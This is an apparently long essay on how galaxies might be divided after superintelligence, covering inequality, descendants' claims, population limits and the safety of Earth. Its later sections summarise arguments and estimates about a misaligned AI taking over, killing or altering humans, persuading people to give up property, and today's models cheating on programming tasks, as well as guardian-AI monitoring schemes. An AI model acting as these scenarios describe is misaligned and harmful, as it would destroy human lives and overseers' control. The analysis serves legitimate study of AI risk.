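Today a family that sells its land can hope to buy some back, or its children can make money in other ways. If superintelligent machines do all the work, people without capital may have no way to catch up. Someone who sold her galaxies in the first year would then stay poorer than the buyer for as long as both lived, which might be a very long time.

How bad this would be depends mainly on what the richer person could do with the extra wealth. Someone with satiable wants might not care if it only paid for a larger house. It would matter more if extra galaxies allowed a longer life, although that applies mostly to minds that run on computers. The gap would also matter to anyone who cares about rank, and to anyone who sold her claim believing she had no linear wants and later found that she did.

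The expectation of permanent inequality could also do harm long before anyone reached another galaxy. If people believe their wealth on a certain date will fix their position for good, they have a strong reason to get rich before then. They may take reckless risks or oppose safety measures that would delay their profits. The supplement describes a version of this problem, predicting that if bargaining power determined the division, people would compete for position during the most dangerous years of AI development, when they should be cooperating.

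The epilogue describes a plan to set aside 10 per cent of resources for people who behaved altruistically. This would reward cooperation, but someone would have to judge who had been altruistic, and ambitious people would soon learn to look generous. With so little set aside, most people might still find it safer to accumulate money.

### Shares that nobody can sell

One remedy is to make each person's share inalienable, so that she can't sell it, borrow against it or lease it for a thousand years. There are precedents for this. Most countries forbid people to sell their organs, Americans cannot sign over their future Social Security payments to someone else, and nobody can legally sell herself into slavery. In each case the law prevents a person from giving up something that her future self may badly need. [Releasing galaxies in stages would be another way to avoid a single irreversible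 division.]

Inalienable shares would prevent the Russian outcome. They would also destroy the galaxies' exchange value, which is the only value galaxies have for many Earth-bound people. The woman with the garden would own two galaxies that she could neither use nor sell. She could still forbid anyone to touch them, but she might have preferred a guarantee of sunlight. Buyers would lose too, because they couldn't get galaxies from people who didn't want them.

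She might use her share by sending machines to mine it and ship the output home. This could work for nearby stars if she was patient, but not for the nine-tenths of affectable galaxies from which nothing could return.

Short leases make little sense as a compromise between allowing and banning the sale of a galaxy five billion light years away. A farmer can rent out a field for ten years and then take it back, but the galaxy's tenant would need more than five billion years to get there, so any lease long enough to be useful would amount to a sale. For most galaxies, the law would therefore have to either let people sell their share or leave them with a share that has no market value.

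A government could instead allow sales and redistribute some of the proceeds. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that this combination of markets and democracy would still work in the far future, because markets would still allocate goods efficiently and democracies could still commit to peaceful redistribution. A government on Earth could tax a galaxy's buyer at the time of sale, but it could never collect revenue from most galaxies once settlers had reached them.

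### Whether the worst-off would be fine

Alexander thinks well-off people worry too much about missing their share. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he addresses people in Silicon Valley who fear that anyone who isn't rich before superintelligence arrives will belong to a "permanent underclass". He tells them "you'll be fine" even if a few oligarchs end up owning everything. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so Alexander's worst case for them is owning a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

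He gives a more sober version in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grew a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market today would become $2.5 million. People with no savings could stay as well off as they are now if charities and governments redistributed 1 per cent of all wealth. If the economy grew a millionfold, as it might if people industrialised the solar system, 0.0001 per cent would be enough. By his figures, Americans already redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government.

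These small percentages would only keep people as well off as they are today, which is a low standard. Someone whose utility has an exponent of 2 would need about a hundred times present consumption to get within 1 per cent of her limit. Giving everyone that much would take 0.01 per cent of an economy that had grown a millionfold, but all of one that had grown a hundredfold. Alexander's reassurance is therefore much stronger if people industrialise the solar system than if growth stops at a hundredfold. He also accepts that people who lose their jobs early could have a very bad time before the growth arrives.

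A moon from Amodei would be a gift, and the recipient would have no say in the terms. A woman who relied on such gifts would have to hope that the donor and his successors stayed generous. If she had a galaxy to sell, she could turn down a poor offer or demand a guarantee for her garden. Alexander regards coups and oligarchy as serious dangers, but more as threats to democracy and freedom than as reasons for a well-off person to fear poverty.

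He also concedes that inequality could be permanent, and that some people might resent a neighbour whose moon was 20 per cent bigger. He suggests they seek other kinds of status, since people admire Dolly Parton and Malala Yousafzai for reasons other than money. That might satisfy someone who wanted a galaxy to impress her neighbours, but not someone who wanted it so that other people could live there.

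## The interests of descendants

Someone who sells her galaxies also gives up what her descendants could have inherited. Even if she has no use for a galaxy, they might, because they could want different things and there could be far more of them than there are people today.

### How long growth could last

Suppose ten billion people each use 10 kW, about four times today's average, and their number grows by 1 per cent a year. Their energy use starts at 10¹⁴ watts. They would need the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, after

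T = ln(3.8 × 10¹²) / ln(1.01) ≈ 2,900 years

There would then be about 4 × 10²² people. Earth would become dangerously hot long before that. The population would pass a trillion after about 460 years, and its waste heat would warm the planet by roughly 6 °C. Almost all the growth would therefore have to happen among descendants living in space.

Other galaxies would do little to prolong growth in descendants' energy use. Ord puts the power of the Milky Way's starlight at 4 × 10³⁷ watts and that of the whole affectable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. If their energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, descendants would need all the light of the Milky Way after about 5,500 years and all the light of the affectable universe after about 7,500. But even light travels only 5,500 light years in 5,500 years, and the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. The growth would have to stop before anyone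 reached another large galaxy.

The volume within reach grows only with the cube of time, so its growth rate after t years is 3/t a year. That rate is 3 per cent after a century, falls below 1 per cent after 300 years and is 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A population can grow faster than its territory for a while if it starts with more than it needs, as people living around the Sun would, but not forever.

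Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. For the Milky Way to still have starlight to spare when the first ships reached Andromeda, the population could grow by only about 0.002 per cent a year, doubling every 32,000 years. Even at that rate, people would need the light of every affectable galaxy within 3.5 million years.

So distant galaxies can postpone the limit for people who multiply very slowly, but they can't remove it. If a population always grows until resources run short, more resources give it more members without making any of them better off. A woman who wants her descendants to live comfortably should worry more about whether they limit their numbers than about how many galaxies she leaves them. If she wants as many descendants as possible, though, her preference is linear, and each additional galaxy is worth as much to her as the one before.

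### Whether the population will keep growing

The United Nations expects the world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline, according to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026). A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself without migration. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) reports that 131 of the 237 countries and areas the UN tracks are below that level and contain about 68 per cent of the world's people.

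In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick think global fertility has probably fallen below replacement in 2026, which no war or pandemic has ever caused. Their model projects that the population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report on their work (红星新闻, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, 2026). They found no country where fertility had clearly stabilised for the long term.

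Low fertility shrinks a population quickly. If women averaged 1.5 children, each generation would be about 71 per cent as large as the one before, and ten billion people would become roughly 350 million in ten generations. There would then be more of the solar system per person than there is now.

These figures assume ordinary lifespans, but the woman with the garden lives for a thousand years. Medicine that kept her healthy might also let her have children for much of that time. One child per century would hardly feel like a large family, but if every woman had children at that rate and nobody died, the population would grow by half every century and 58-fold in a thousand years.

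Some groups may also keep growing while averages fall. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers a future in which competition between settlers favours those who use resources only to reproduce and claim more space. Settlers who spent resources on anything else would gradually fall behind. Assadi suggests that modern prosperity could be a brief interval between two Malthusian periods, when population grows until most people have barely enough to live on.

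Assadi uses the rise of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Few people would have chosen that outcome, but nobody could have prevented it.

A small, growing group would be enough to reverse a population decline. Suppose ten million people form a community that grows by 1 per cent a year, while the other ten billion people shrink in number by 0.5 per cent a year. After about 460 years, each population would number roughly a billion. After about 700 years, the community alone would number ten billion. If it kept growing at the same rate and used 10 kW per person, it would need the Sun's whole output after 3,600 years, compared with 2,900 years if all ten billion people had grown at that rate from the start.

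That calculation assumes that children keep their parents' habits. At 1 per cent a year, the community grows by about 35 per cent in a 30-year generation, so it would stop growing if slightly more than a quarter of each generation adopted the majority's way of life. 红星新闻 reports that fertility is falling in rich and poor countries, in conservative and liberal societies, and among people of different religions. Large families therefore seem hard to sustain on average under modern conditions. But Assadi's argument requires only a few communities that kept their children in the community, since these could still matter a great deal over a thousand years.

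### Children who want the stars

The second worry doesn't depend on numbers. A village of people who love their gardens could sell their claim to every galaxy and be content with the deal. A girl born there three centuries later might want to found a colony and find that her ancestors had sold every place she could do so. She could reasonably feel trapped in an unfair deal.

Such changes are likely, since children rarely copy their parents' values exactly. Assadi names generational turnover as a major reason that values change. Long lives would slow that turnover, though the woman with the garden might change her own mind several times in a thousand years.

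The unfairness would be worse if the original shares depended on wealth. *If the stars were given out today* estimates that dividing the affectable universe according to present wealth would give a person with between $1 billion and $50 billion around 200,000 Milky Ways' worth of stars, and a person in the poorest group 3 per cent of one Milky Way's worth. If their heirs kept these holdings, one child born a million years from now could own almost seven million times as much as another because of their ancestors' wealth in the 2020s.

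One remedy is a right to move between the zones. The original contract could reserve territory for children from Earth who wanted to start a colony, and let settlers' children move to Earth if they accepted the rules that protect its way of life. Children from either side might also get extra leeway while they adjusted.

The right to leave Earth seems to require few stars. If 1 per cent of a population of ten billion left in each 30-year generation, and every million emigrants received one star, the 100 million emigrants would use 100 stars per generation. At that rate, 100 billion stars, roughly the number in the Milky Way, would last 30 billion years. The colonists' descendants might want more stars, so the contract would have to specify whether the right belonged only to people born on Earth or also to their descendants.

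The right to return is harder to provide. If a trillion people lived within travelling distance of Earth and 1 per cent of them came, Earth's population of ten billion would double. Earth would need a quota, and some people with the right would wait a long time. Settlers in the nine-tenths of affectable galaxies from which nothing can come back could never use it.

A right to leave is also hard to reconcile with the firewalls in *Stratified Utopia*, which keep news of distant societies from reaching Earth. To decide whether to join a colony, a person would need at least an honest description of it, which might unsettle some of their neighbours.

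*Stratified Utopia* also raises the possibility that people with ordinary values might deliberately lock those values in, knowing that if they later came to want galaxies, they would be competing for things they had already given away. For parents, this would mean raising children who never wanted to leave. It might prevent complaints about the deal, but only by shaping the people who would have complained, and many parents would find that more troubling than having sold the galaxies.

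### Whether one generation can bind the next

In 1787 future US president John Adams predicted that America's new institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years. In a passage Assadi quotes, he warned that if Americans began wrongly, they might never return to the right path except by accident. Two years later Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living.

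Jefferson's rule would make long agreements impossible, and people often bind later generations without obvious injustice. Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867 for $7.2 million. A Russian born today has no share in Alaska's oil, but few people would say the sale wronged her. She can still buy land elsewhere, and her country can still trade for oil. If her ancestors had sold every place that anyone could ever reach, she would have a much stronger complaint. The fairness of binding later generations therefore depends largely on how much is left for them to decide.

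An agreement that expires might be no kinder to descendants than a permanent one. *Stratified Utopia* compares dividing the cosmos by place with dividing it by time, in which case all of it would be used according to ordinary values for a million years and more exotic ones afterwards. People born after that deadline would lose Earth, including every sacred site on it. A division by place would let them keep Earth, though the boundary would still stop some of them from getting what they wanted elsewhere.

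The essay also questions whether contracts made today can bind parties in the far future. If one side later wants the other's resources, it may try to take them. A fair deal may last longer than a harsh one because fewer people will have a reason to break it. This gives the original parties a selfish reason to think about descendants, at least if they expect to live for thousands of years.

Forethought faces the same difficulty with its proposal to send a guardian AI on every probe. The guardians would enforce a universal code, and Forethought accepts that this would be a lock-in event, meaning a choice very hard to reverse. The code could block moral progress if it were too hard to change, but someone might rewrite it for bad ends if it were too easy.

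Forethought suggests letting legitimate authorities update the code, for instance after a vote, and delaying the probes until people have reflected on what it should contain. But an update from Earth would take billions of years to reach many galaxies, so a vote could not quickly correct an early mistake there. The guardians could also switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies for good. Under some cosmological theories, most lives would come after that point, so only a small fraction of all people would live under the guardians.

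A deal to divide up the galaxies also binds the people who will later be born in them. If a dictator receives a tenth of the galaxies in return for leaving everyone else alone, enormous numbers of people could grow up under his rules. The buyers and sellers on Earth might all be satisfied, but the worst effects would fall on people who took no part in the deal and might have no way to leave.

### People who would not otherwise exist

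It is unclear whether distant descendants could have grounds to complain about how the cosmos was divided. A person comes from one particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had met a year later, they would have had a different child. Such a large decision would affect where people lived, whom they met and when they had children. After a few generations, almost nobody alive would have existed if the decision had gone the other way.

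The girl who wants a colony would never have been born without the sale, so she can't say that she would have been better off if her ancestors had kept their galaxies. If her life is worth living, the sale seems not to have harmed her. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made famous.

Many philosophers accept the reasoning about identity but deny that it excuses the decision. Suppose a couple can conceive a child now who will be in constant pain, or wait two months and conceive a healthy one. The child in pain would never exist if they waited, yet most people think they should wait. On this view, it is worse to bring about a future in which people have worse lives, even if none of those people could have had better ones. Others think a decision can violate a person's rights without making her worse off, but they would have to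 explain how someone who doesn't exist yet can have a right to a galaxy.

The girl also has a simpler complaint, which the puzzle doesn't affect. She can object to the way the galaxies' owners now refuse to let her settle an empty planet they don't use, rather than to what her ancestors did three hundred years before her birth. She exists when they refuse, and she would be better off if they agreed. The owners could answer that they hold the planet under a valid contract, but then they would have to defend the contract itself. Children who were already alive when the sale happened can object to the sale directly, because it didn't affect whether they were born.

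### What it costs to wait

Leaving galaxies for descendants to allocate means leaving some unclaimed, and the expansion of the universe puts a price on that delay. The yearly loss of one part in five billion follows from how fast the edge of the affectable universe closes in. It is 16.5 billion light years away and comes closer by about one light year every year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion. Longer delays, on figures from Ord, would leave these shares within reach:

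| Years of waiting | Share of today's reachable galaxies that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.98% |
| 10 million | 99.8% |
| 100 million | 98% |
| 1 billion | 80% |
| 10 billion | 20% |
| 150 billion | about 55 galaxies in all |

Delaying settlement loses thousands of stars every second, but Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the relative loss is what matters. He estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the craft, the chance of a successful launch or the use people make of each galaxy by one part in five billion. A thousand-year debate would lose one part in five million of the total. Even someone who values happy lives in proportion to their number should accept that loss if the debate made the outcome very slightly better.

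Some starlight also goes to waste while people deliberate. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole radiates 5.7 per cent. If future engineers can use energy from black holes in this way, the starlight lost during the delay will hardly matter.

People who want something within their own lifetimes lose more by waiting. Waiting also works only if everyone does it. If one craft launched a thousand years before the others and travelled at the same speed, it would stay about a thousand light years ahead and could reach each galaxy first.

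### Releasing the galaxies in stages

The space governance supplement to *AI 2040* suggests distributing 10 per cent of resources now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on. People could then correct mistakes between rounds, and descendants who wanted galaxies could get them without overturning an old agreement.

Almost no galaxies would be lost during the first few delays, but many could be lost during the last ones. If each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the tenth round would come after ten billion years. Assuming each round contained a random selection of galaxies, about 10 per cent of all galaxies would be out of reach before anyone could claim them, almost all from the last two rounds. Releasing all the remaining galaxies after 100 million years would reduce the loss to about 0.6 per cent.

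People could also release cosmic resources in stages, by distance. They could divide up everything within 1,000 light years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later competition or civic process. The first region contains roughly ten million stars, far more than Earth-bound people need, and almost the whole affectable universe would stay unassigned. However, the shells would have very unequal resources, since well over a thousand of those between the Milky Way and Andromeda contain hardly any stars.

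Probes could leave before anyone had decided who would own their destinations. A probe travelling at half the speed of light takes 10,000 years to reach a destination 5,000 light years away, while a radio message takes 5,000. People on Earth could therefore debate for 5,000 years after launch and still get their decision there in time. If the probe travelled at 99 per cent of light speed, they would have only about 50 years.

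Both schemes are vulnerable to people who multiply to win later rounds. If an uploaded mind and all its copies each made one new copy a year, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 years. If each copy counted as a person, they would take almost half of the shares in the round a century later, even if they made no more copies. Biological families would need more time. Ten million people growing by 3 per cent a year would make up less than 2 per cent of a world of ten billion after a century. Even at 1 per cent growth, however, they would number about 210 billion by the thousand-year round.

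Treating all copies of a person as one claimant would block the fastest way to multiply claims. That seems fair at first, but two copies who have spent 500 years apart, with different friends and work, are hard to regard as one person. The rule also wouldn't stop parents from raising many children to vote as they do. Banning such an upbringing would require someone to judge which beliefs the children had formed freely, and could violate the rights of both parents and children.

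Shares could instead follow descent. Each person alive at the first round would start a line with a fixed claim on every later round, and their descendants would divide that claim among themselves. Nobody could gain galaxies for their line by having more children or making more copies. But one of ten thousand heirs would get a ten-thousandth of what an only heir received, though neither chose the size of their family.

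## Whether Earth is safe when others hold everything else

A woman who wants only her garden can do without galaxies as long as she keeps the garden. An agreement might guarantee it to her for ever, but somebody would have to enforce that agreement against people or machines far stronger than anyone on Earth. Whoever controls a single star like the Sun has hundreds of billions of times as much energy as people on Earth could safely use. Wanting little would not stop anyone that powerful from taking her sunlight if they came to want it.

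Most writing on whether Earth would be safe concerns a superintelligent AI that has taken power from humanity. Much of the reasoning also applies to uploaded minds or settlers' descendants, once they are strong enough to take whatever they want.

### Seventy-seven dollars' worth of sunlight

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2024, argues that the size of the solar system wouldn't keep Earth safe from superintelligent AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote it in reply to some enthusiasts for rapid AI development who expect such an AI to leave Earth alone because it would have so much else. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap and give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the energy. Yudkowsky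 compares this to the same fraction of the $170 billion then held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which is $77. Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who might like it, even though he would hardly notice the loss.

Yudkowsky also doubts that people could buy the sunlight. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. Trading 30 of Freedonia's buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs cuts this to 25 hours for Freedonia and 45 for Sylvania. But the calculation assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive and keep their land whatever happens. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the price of their hay, and some were slaughtered for glue.

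To justify their use of Earth's sunlight economically, people would have to use it more productively than the AI could, which seems unlikely. If the AI used all of it to power computers as efficient as the human brain, it could run about 860,000 minds for each of ten billion people.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI that cared about people could keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, while an AI that didn't care at all would have no reason to give up even a trivial amount. He is right about both cases, but the size of the solar system still matters if an AI cares about people only slightly. Such an AI might not keep them alive if doing so took a large share of its resources, and in a large solar system it would take a very small share.

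Some commenters on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* criticize the comparison with Arnault, who has given tens of millions of dollars to charity. One points out that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which people grant more readily than a gift. Another thinks Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. A third replies with an imaginary speech by a much later AI, which says that if it spared an Earth for humans, all the AI systems that came between humans and itself would want one too.

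Another commenter argues that killing people would also have drawbacks for an AI, because people would fight back and other AI systems might stop trusting an AI that preyed on the weak. This assumes that people can resist effectively and that other powerful AI systems are watching. If one AI were far ahead of everyone else, both assumptions might be false.

### How far a little concern would go

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares had already argued, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), that an AI with no interest in people would use up the Sun and burn the living world for fuel. It would also have reason to get rid of people because they might build a rival AI. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of the world's income is about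 $100 a year, and human societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. By that estimate, an AI would need to care about people only very slightly to spare them.

Carl Shulman, who largely agrees with Christiano, answered the worry about a rival AI. He argued that an AI could guard against people without killing them, because several superintelligent police for each person would use little energy compared with what people need to stay alive.

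Christiano thinks damage to Earth's climate is more likely to kill people than a shell around the Sun. Balbi and Lingam's formula implies that Earth might start losing its oceans once energy use on the planet reached about 9 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 4,700 times today's. If industry doubled every month, energy use would reach that level in about a year. To keep people alive, an AI would have to slow down or move its factories into space, which Christiano guesses would delay it by about a month.

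Ryan Greenblatt makes a fuller estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He also expects that keeping people alive would delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Since a year's delay would put one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach, a month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion. He sees an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, perhaps because it might later meet aliens who would reward it, but around a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AI might be impatient or racing against other AI systems, or it might never get round to it, as human organisations rarely get round to easy tasks unrelated to their main work.

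Greenblatt's guesses about extinction, if a misaligned AI takes over, are:

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth that makes Earth uninhabitable | 15% |
| The takeover itself, or the AI's efforts to keep power | 5% |
| An active wish to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% |

Together these come to about 25 per cent. Greenblatt also expects many deaths in the cases where some people survive, so on average about half of humanity would die. A commenter on his notes thinks the chance that an AI would care even a little is 10 to 15 per cent at most, which would make extinction much more likely.

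The same commenter sketches an AI that loses one unit of utility for every person it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it uses. To this AI, killing eight billion people is as bad as losing eight million stars. It would leave a gap in the shell for Earth's sunlight, because doing so gives up less than a billionth of one star. But if 10²² stars are within reach, delay loses about 58,000 of them every second, so it would wait only a little over two minutes to save everyone. An AI willing to give up a billionth of everything it could ever own would wait about five years. Greenblatt has this more generous AI in mind. Whether training would produce it depends on how an AI's concern for people scales with its wealth, which we can't infer from how little sunlight Earth needs.

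Yudkowsky and Soares later argued, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI's other preferences would distort any slight concern for people. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise alter those humans. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. They think only a very particular kind of caring would leave people free and well, and that hurried development is unlikely to produce it.

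The book's website also warns against relying on an AI with limited wants. An AI that needed only a few solar systems would still start on Earth, and could ruin the planet while gathering its first materials. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies compares this with the way people have endangered chimpanzees. Few people wish chimpanzees harm, and many try to protect them, but others want the land and wood.

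Christiano still worries about AI despite his case for mercy. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that when he joined OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. He added that "most people could die".

Survival might also fall well short of what Earth-bound people want. Greenblatt says that an AI that cared very little about people could boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as uploads. He estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of all resources, while uploads might take a trillionth. The woman with the garden might therefore live and still lose everything she wanted to keep. Even if Greenblatt's figures are right, she would worry far more about who controls the Sun than about how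 many galaxies she owns.

### Whether property rights would survive

The value of owning galaxies would depend on others respecting the owner's claim. *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) argues that an AI would have no reason to respect it. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they hold only while someone powerful enforces them. The Aztecs owned a great deal of gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. An AI might not need force, since it could probably persuade people to sign their property away. Several AI systems might respect one another's property and still ignore humans' claims, much as people ignore the territories that dogs mark on trees. Even a benevolent AI might see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

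In a reply in the comments, Scott Alexander agrees that a misaligned AI would leave nobody with anything. An AI that pursued the moral good might redistribute everything, but he thinks such an AI would be very hard to build and that companies are not trying to build one. He argues that AI might instead keep following its specification, the document in which a company sets out how its models should behave. It would then serve its users, obey the law and defer to a board that might come to include government officials. The people in charge would have money invested in the existing order and little time to replace it, so property could survive.

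An executive who wanted to seize power would then have to change the specification openly, or get many employees to help change it in secret. Alexander compares this to a hospital director trying to get staff to poison patients he dislikes. Others in the thread reply that today's models still cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they have not really absorbed their specifications. They add that a whole company might act against outsiders even if its chief executive could not do so alone.

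Whoever is right, legal title to a galaxy would do little to help someone on Earth keep her garden. Courts and police can protect the garden directly if they survive, and if they don't, her title to the galaxy will be as worthless as her title to the garden. While institutions last, she could use the galaxy's market value to hire lawyers or win allies, but money in a bank on Earth would work equally well.

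### Why distant galaxies can't rescue Earth

Even if a human on Earth kept her distant galaxies and filled them with loyal machines, they could not come to her aid in time, because neither her call for help nor the machines can travel faster than light.

| Where the help is | Shortest time for a call and an answer |
|---|---|
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds |
| Near the Sun | 17 minutes |
| Jupiter | 1.2 to 1.7 hours |
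| The nearest star | 8.5 years |
| A star 1,000 light years away | 2,000 years |
| Andromeda | 5 million years |
| A galaxy now more than 8.2 billion light years away | No answer can ever arrive |

Her machines could still threaten revenge, but punishment five million years away would deter only an attacker who planned that far ahead. She would also have to trust the machines to stay loyal for all that time.

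Most ways of harming Earth also start nearby. A sunshade built to cool the planet could, if it were large enough, let its owner decide how cold Earth became. Someone who could steer asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. The settlers' equipment would be dangerous too. A 30-gram replicator moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 100,000 tons of TNT, more than six times the Hiroshima bomb. A launcher that can send one to each of 116 million galaxies could aim them all at Earth instead, with thousands of times the combined energy of today's nuclear weapons. People who controlled the solar system could watch for such threats or forbid them. Owning Andromeda would not help anyone stop an attack, because news of it would take 2.5 million years to get there.

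### Attack and defence between the stars

If defenders usually beat attackers in space, Earth might be safe from anyone outside the solar system. Lasers seem to favour attackers because no warning can arrive before the beam does, but the beam cannot change course once fired. A discussion of space war by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives the example of an attacker in Andromeda, which would see its target as it was 2.5 million years ago and wait another 2.5 million years for its beam to arrive. By then, any target that can change its own course could have moved away.

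Dodging works over shorter distances too. Suppose an attacker one light year away fires a beam at a space habitat that constantly changes direction, accelerating at one ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity. The attacker sees where the habitat was a year ago, and the beam takes another year to arrive. In those two years, the habitat could move about 13 times the distance from Earth to the Sun.

An invading ship has to carry the fuel it needs to stop at its destination, a problem discussed in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. A ship travelling at half the speed of light, with exhaust leaving at a tenth of light speed, would need 242 tons of braking fuel for every ton that arrived. Defenders can build their weapons from local material. But a missile that only has to hit its target doesn't need to brake, so destroying a distant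 place is much easier than capturing it.

Much of this reassurance does not apply to Earth. Settlers could scatter and keep moving, but people who stay on or near Earth depend on a large target that cannot dodge, and an attacker at the nearest star could calculate very precisely where it will be when a missile arrives. An attacker who wanted only resources would gain little by destroying Earth, but one who feared that Earth might build a rival AI would have a reason to do so.

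### Dangers that distance does not remove

Even if nobody attacked Earth, people far away could destroy it by accident. Some physicists think empty space may not be in its most stable state. If so, a sufficiently powerful experiment might start a bubble of more stable space that grew at close to the speed of light. The bubble would destroy all matter in its path, and nobody on Earth would see it coming. Forethought lists this among several speculative catastrophes that a single reckless civilisation might cause, and hopes that physics rules it out.

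A bubble that began when settlers arrived could reach Earth from only a tenth of affectable galaxies, because nothing can return from the rest. If 10²² stars are within reach, that tenth contains about 10²¹. If settlers occupied all of those galaxies, the average chance of disaster per star would have to stay below one in 10²³ to keep the total risk to Earth under 1 per cent. A rule that bound everybody could remove nearly all of the danger, but if the woman with the garden forbade dangerous experiments only in her own two galaxies, she would remove just a billionth of it, even if both were within range.

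Races for resources are another danger. If anyone can keep whatever they reach first, settlers may use huge amounts of energy to make their probes slightly faster. Forethought is unsure how much energy this could waste. The danger to Earth would start with competition over the Sun, the nearest source of energy for launches. Heavier and faster craft take far more energy to launch, so rivals who wanted to send them would have a strong reason to compete for all of its light.

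Someone with no use for Earth could still endanger it by making threats. If many galaxy owners loved Earth, a hostile power could demand their galaxies in exchange for leaving the planet alone. Greenblatt thinks an AI might harm people to carry out a threat, and that the results would probably be worse than death. People living on Earth who owned valuable galaxies might be more tempting targets, since they would have more to hand over.

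Earth might not gain much by making threats of its own. Jordan Stone, who writes about the risks of interstellar settlement, imagines two superpowers, only one of which can expand to other stars. The other could threaten nuclear war unless it received half the galaxy, but Stone doubts anyone would believe its leaders were willing to destroy their own country over that. The threat of retaliation may discourage an attack on a country's territory but is a poor way to get a say in what happens elsewhere.

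### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought wants the guardian AI on each probe to enforce rules over such distances. Its August 2026 proposal calls the guardian a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people from violence, theft and broken contracts. A government on Earth can punish offenders afterwards, but the guardian has to be there already. If settlers conquered a distant galaxy, the neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years, and each would prefer to let somebody else fight the war.

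After landing, the guardian would make sure it remained stronger than anyone in the colony by watching large factories and checking any new superintelligent AI. It would inspect how the colony used its computers, and would let new probes leave only if they carried copies of the guardian. It might also collect taxes for shared purposes, such as defence against aliens. In other matters the colonists would govern themselves.

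The guardians could also make long-distance bargains possible. Someone on Earth who wanted happy people to live in Andromeda could pay a settler there to support them. Without a guardian to check on him, he could cheat her and she might not find out for millions of years.

Forethought has serious reservations about its own idea. If all the guardians shared a fault, every colony would be in danger at once. Different designs would avoid this, but they would also make it more likely that at least one is faulty. If each design had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, using one design would mean a 1 per cent chance that every guardian fails. With a hundred designs, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one fails, though probably in only a few colonies. Varied designs would therefore protect better against local tyranny, while a single design would protect better against anything that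 one colony could use to destroy everyone.

The guardians would also have to watch people closely, which some would regard as a loss of freedom even if the scheme worked well. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme unless engineers could guarantee that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code. No existing technology offers that guarantee or the perfect reliability the scheme requires.

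Earth's safety would depend largely on who controlled the launches. One probe without a guardian could found a colony that sent out more, so the scheme works only if somebody can stop every unauthorised craft before it leaves the solar system. Whoever had that power could also threaten Earth. People on Earth would need a share of that power and a say in the code before they could rely on the guardians for protection.

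### Whether expansion itself is the danger

The political scientist Daniel Deudney would rather prevent most of this expansion. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that settling even the solar system would make Earth less safe. In his view, the most important effect of rockets so far has been to let countries deliver nuclear weapons across the world in under an hour. Methods for deflecting asteroids would likewise give people a weapon that could do far more damage than the rare natural impacts they are meant to prevent.

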